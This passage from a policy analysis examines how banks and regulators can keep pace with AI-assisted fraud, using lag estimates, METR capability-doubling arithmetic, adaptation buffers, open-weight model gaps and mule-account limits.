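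Australia will provide a broader test, because its framework covers banks, phone companies and platforms together. *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention* (Gupta, 2026) dates their legal accountability from 1 July 2026, but according to the regulator ASIC, most duties start on 31 March 2027. That is 25 months after the law took effect.

### Published data

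France's central bank published fraud figures while it pressed banks and merchants to adopt 3-D Secure, and Australia's fraud-rate limits require consistent reporting. Data can also shorten the decision lag, because legislatures are more likely to act on measured losses.

Publishing firms' fraud data seems to be a weak mechanism on its own. When Britain's regulator published refund and fraud rates for named firms, there was no clear sign that customers left the worst performers.

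The figures also arrive late. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported UK Finance's results for the first half of 2026 on 26 November, almost five months after the half-year ended. That is fast for an official series. The Federal Reserve, for example, surveys US debit card fraud only every two years. A bank that waited for such figures before changing its defences would always be responding to an earlier scam. The figures are more useful for checking whether a defence worked, and many effect lags in the table are unknown largely because no such figures were available.

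### How the five mechanisms apply to AI scams

A mechanism that worked against copied cards may fail when the victim makes the payment willingly, the criminal is abroad and the scam script changes every week.

| Mechanism | Quick to update? | Works when the victim consents? | Reaches foreign criminals? | Depends on spotting AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and control together | Yes, each firm can change its own defences | Yes, if refunds cover authorised payments | Only through domestic accounts, adverts and phone lines | No |
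| Fixed deadline | No | Depends on what the rule requires | No, it binds domestic firms | Only if the rule demands AI detection |
| One operator can update it | Yes, within days or weeks | Partly, since the customer may ignore a warning | Yes, if the payment passes through the operator | Usually not |
| Compulsory participation | Slow to start, then depends on the design | Yes, for shared data on receiving accounts | Only through domestic firms | No |
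| Published data | Months late | Yes, if victims report | Counts their victims, not the criminals | Only in counts of AI fraud |

Passcodes and other checks that the real customer is paying don't stop fraud in which the customer is tricked into agreeing to the payment. A rule that makes the bank refund the customer still works against this fraud, because it gives the bank a reason to prevent the payment even when the customer agreed to it.

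None of the five directly reaches a scam compound in Southeast Asia. But a criminal there needs a British account to receive an instant British transfer, and British rules apply to the bank that opened the account. This indirect reach ends when the victim sends the money abroad.

The last column is the most encouraging, because banks can recognise a mule account from its payments without knowing whether a person or a program wrote the messages. A defence that relied on recognising cloned voices would be weak from the start and probably get weaker, since listeners can barely tell a cloned voice from a real one.

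Together, the answers support making firms bear fraud losses if they can update their own defences. Mandates and deadlines seem better suited to arrangements that change slowly, such as who pays and who must share data, than to specific detection methods.

### How much can change during a lag

If something doubles at a steady rate, its growth over a lag is:

growth factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

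The most quoted doubling time for AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI grew by 26 per cent in 2025, a rate at which they would double every 36 months.

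| Lag | AI time horizons | Reported US cybercrime losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (installing Falcon at one bank) | × 1.5 | × 1.04 |
| 10 months (British refund rule, from final text to start) | × 7 | × 1.2 |
| 3 years (British chip rollout, middle estimate) | × 1,000 | × 2 |
| 7 years (British decision on refunds) | × 10 million | × 5 |

The ten-month row is the most useful because the British refund rule was one of the quickest national measures. Even so, AI systems could in principle have progressed from one-hour to seven-hour tasks between the rule's final text and the first refund.

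The seven-year row extrapolates the trend too far. It turns a one-hour task into one of about 5,000 working years, which nobody knows how to test. One of the original time-horizon researchers, writing for METR (2026), warned that even speculating about horizons of months or years is fraught.

The factor of seven depends on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. A change of up to 10 per cent from 3.6 months would give a factor between 6 and 8.5. The period used to estimate the trend matters more. In January 2026, METR described the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months, which gives a factor of about 3 over the same ten months.

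### Why neither number forecasts AI fraud

METR measures mostly software tasks, and progress on those doesn't carry over evenly to other work. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Software is also easy to check automatically, which helps in training. Epoch AI, a research group, cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Writing a message that a stranger will trust is one such task.

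Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons may also overstate how well AI performs in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's measure with company data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI recorded and 41 times Google's.

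These objections all suggest that a factor of seven is too high for fraud, but it could be too low because fraud requires less reliability. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. A scammer can make money with a system that fails 99 times in 100, as long as each attempt is cheap. AI could therefore become useful to criminals well before it is reliable enough for accounting.

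A longer time horizon may also be irrelevant to some fraud, since copying a voice for a five-minute call doesn't require a system that can do a week of programming. It should matter more for romance and investment scams, in which software would have to keep a story consistent for weeks and decide when to ask for money.

The loss figures measure money, which is closer to what matters, but they mix AI scams with every other kind of internet crime and depend on victims reporting their losses. They also reflect the defences in place at the time, so they can't show how fast losses would grow if criminals' tools improved and the defences didn't.

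The true figure also need not fall between the two numbers. Fully automated scams could grow more than sevenfold in ten months because they start from almost nothing, and total scam losses could fall over the same period if banks closed enough mule accounts. A forecast would need separate estimates of how many people criminals contact, how many of those pay, how much each loses and how much of the money the criminals keep.

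### Adaptation buffers

Institutions can respond before the first theft. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During that gap, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

The buffer ends because any fixed capability gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6m of computing. Two years later, one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can track the few firms at the frontier, but controlling a capability that costs less every year means watching more and more people. Toner argues that such control would become more invasive and less effective.

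Toner gives two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Three months' extra warning would help a bank as much as three months' delay, if the bank acted on the warning.

For voice copying, the length of the buffer depends heavily on what counts as wide availability. It lasted about a year from Google's research of June 2018 if free software is enough, and more than four years if criminals needed an easy online service. The US telecoms regulator opened its inquiry into AI calls in November 2023, after the buffer had ended by either measure. A longer buffer might not have helped much if nobody had used it.

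### The case for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues separate measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm once people have those capabilities. They call the second group adaptation and divide it into three types by when they act. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

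Suppose a criminal clones a supplier's voice to redirect a £50,000 payment. Avoidance includes making it hard to open a mule account or rent a convincing phone number. Defence could be a company rule that staff call the supplier back on a known number and two people approve any change of account. If the payment still goes through, the remedy is to freeze the money and return it.

A refund can act at two of these points. It is a remedy for the victim, and making the receiving bank pay for it also encourages avoidance, because that bank then has a reason to turn money mules away. This helps explain why shifting losses from one party to another can also reduce them.

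Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. Payment institutions have mostly been slow to choose responses and poor at measuring results, so by this definition their resilience has been modest, even where individual defences worked.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue that resilience should come before restrictions on AI. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can't delay misuse for long unless governments also control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would require licences for new models and growing powers over research. It would also burden companies and legitimate users for harm that others commit.

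The main precedent is computer security. For years, free tools have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders made good use of them because they had better access to their own systems. Banks have a similar advantage, since they see every payment into an account while a criminal sees only their own payments.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. They accept that attackers, unlike institutions, don't have to reorganise before they can use a new tool, and that early internet attacks completely upset the balance for a while. They also concede that resilience requires many bodies to work together, which US governments do badly. The payment record supports this last point, since decision lags were around ten years even in countries that had capable regulators and agreed that fraud was bad.

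### Is three months long enough?

An obvious objection to relying on buffers is that they have become very short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a broad index of abilities, Claude Fable 5.1. The closed model had reached that score 93 days before 3 December, and only 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. For several other flagship releases, the gap was between 71 and 175 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method and estimates the lag at about 4.4 months.

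Preparation can take much longer than that. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) say in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They are writing about AI companies rather than banks, but that is similar to the time the quicker chip rollouts took. Even the British refund rule, once the regulator had finished writing it, took three times as long as Raschka's gap to take effect.

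Toner accepts that buffers may turn out too short, and adds that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much more capable, leaving no buffer. That risk might be a reason to hold back open-weight models for longer. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning them in 2026 and decided against it.

For scams, though, the gap between open and closed models may be the wrong measure of how long institutions have to prepare. The scam compound workers that Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, a closed model, through an ordinary service. For polishing and translating messages, the time to prepare ended when that service opened to the public. Delaying open-weight models would matter more for uses that closed services detect and block. So far, those services' safeguards have done little to stop friendly messages that contain no request for money.

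The gap could also be longer than 93 days for a defender with inside information, since Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores earlier with private models. A company might find that an unreleased model could run a convincing investment scam by itself, but banks would gain those extra weeks only if the company warned them.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether each new capability requires a new defence. If it does, institutions are too slow, because no national rule in the table went from first fraud to adoption in close to three months. If existing defences only need an update, three months is workable. A bank could install Falcon in less than three months, and modern fraud models can be retrained much faster. Even a regulator can sometimes act that quickly under an old law, as when the US telecoms regulator ruled on AI voices 18 days after the New Hampshire calls.

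This makes the slow work more urgent. A country that has already decided who pays for fraud losses, connected its banks and given someone the power to freeze accounts can use a three-month buffer to adjust its controls, but one that starts those tasks when the new capability appears will probably finish them several model generations later.

### Mule accounts and payment holds

However a criminal persuades the victim, the money still has to go somewhere. If V is the money victims are ready to send each month and M is the amount criminals can receive and move out of reach, then:

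money stolen = the smaller of V and M

Suppose V is £10m and M is £12m. If AI multiplies V by seven, thefts rise to £12m rather than £70m until criminals find more ways to move money. The formula oversimplifies, since criminals can put their largest thefts through their safest accounts, but it explains why better persuasion may not raise losses in proportion.

Mule accounts determine much of M for domestic transfers. If an average of £5,000 passes through each mule account before the bank closes it, criminals need 200 accounts to steal £1m and 1,400 to steal £7m. If banks halve the amount that gets through each account, stealing £7m takes 2,800 accounts. Criminals must recruit, buy or fake every account, and each one gives a bank another chance to notice the pattern.

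AI can also raise M. Forged images help criminals open accounts, and they could use software to recruit mules as they do to court victims. Neither hides the payments, so monitoring the flow of money should hold up better than checking documents.

Holding a payment works for some scams and hardly at all for others. PYMNTS's *Fraud’s Loyalty Tax*, based on a survey of 9,524 US consumers, describes scammers as working on two clocks. Some get their money within an hour of approaching the victim, but others court the victim for weeks first. If h is the length of the hold, m is the time by which half of victims realise what has happened, and the chance of realising stays constant, the hold saves a share of them equal to:

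1 − 2^(−h/m)

For a hurried call from a fake bank, m might be one day, and a 24-hour hold would save half the victims. For a fake investment, m might be a year, and the same hold would save about 0.2 per cent. These values of m are invented, and a call from the victim's real bank during the hold could raise both shares. Freezing the receiving account as soon as any victim reports it is more useful against slow scams, because it protects people who haven't yet realised they are victims.

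Recent British results give reason not to expect too much of these controls. Refunds, name checks and powers to delay payments were all in force in the first half of 2026, yet Business Quarter reports that APP losses rose by 22 per cent from a year earlier, to £316m. Cases of unauthorised fraud fell by 17 per cent over the same period. Some of the APP losses came from older scams that victims had only just reported, so the rise doesn't show that the controls failed, but it does suggest that they haven't firmly capped M.

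This may be partly because criminals do not need a British money mule when victims send the money abroad or pass it on through cryptocurrency accounts in their own names.
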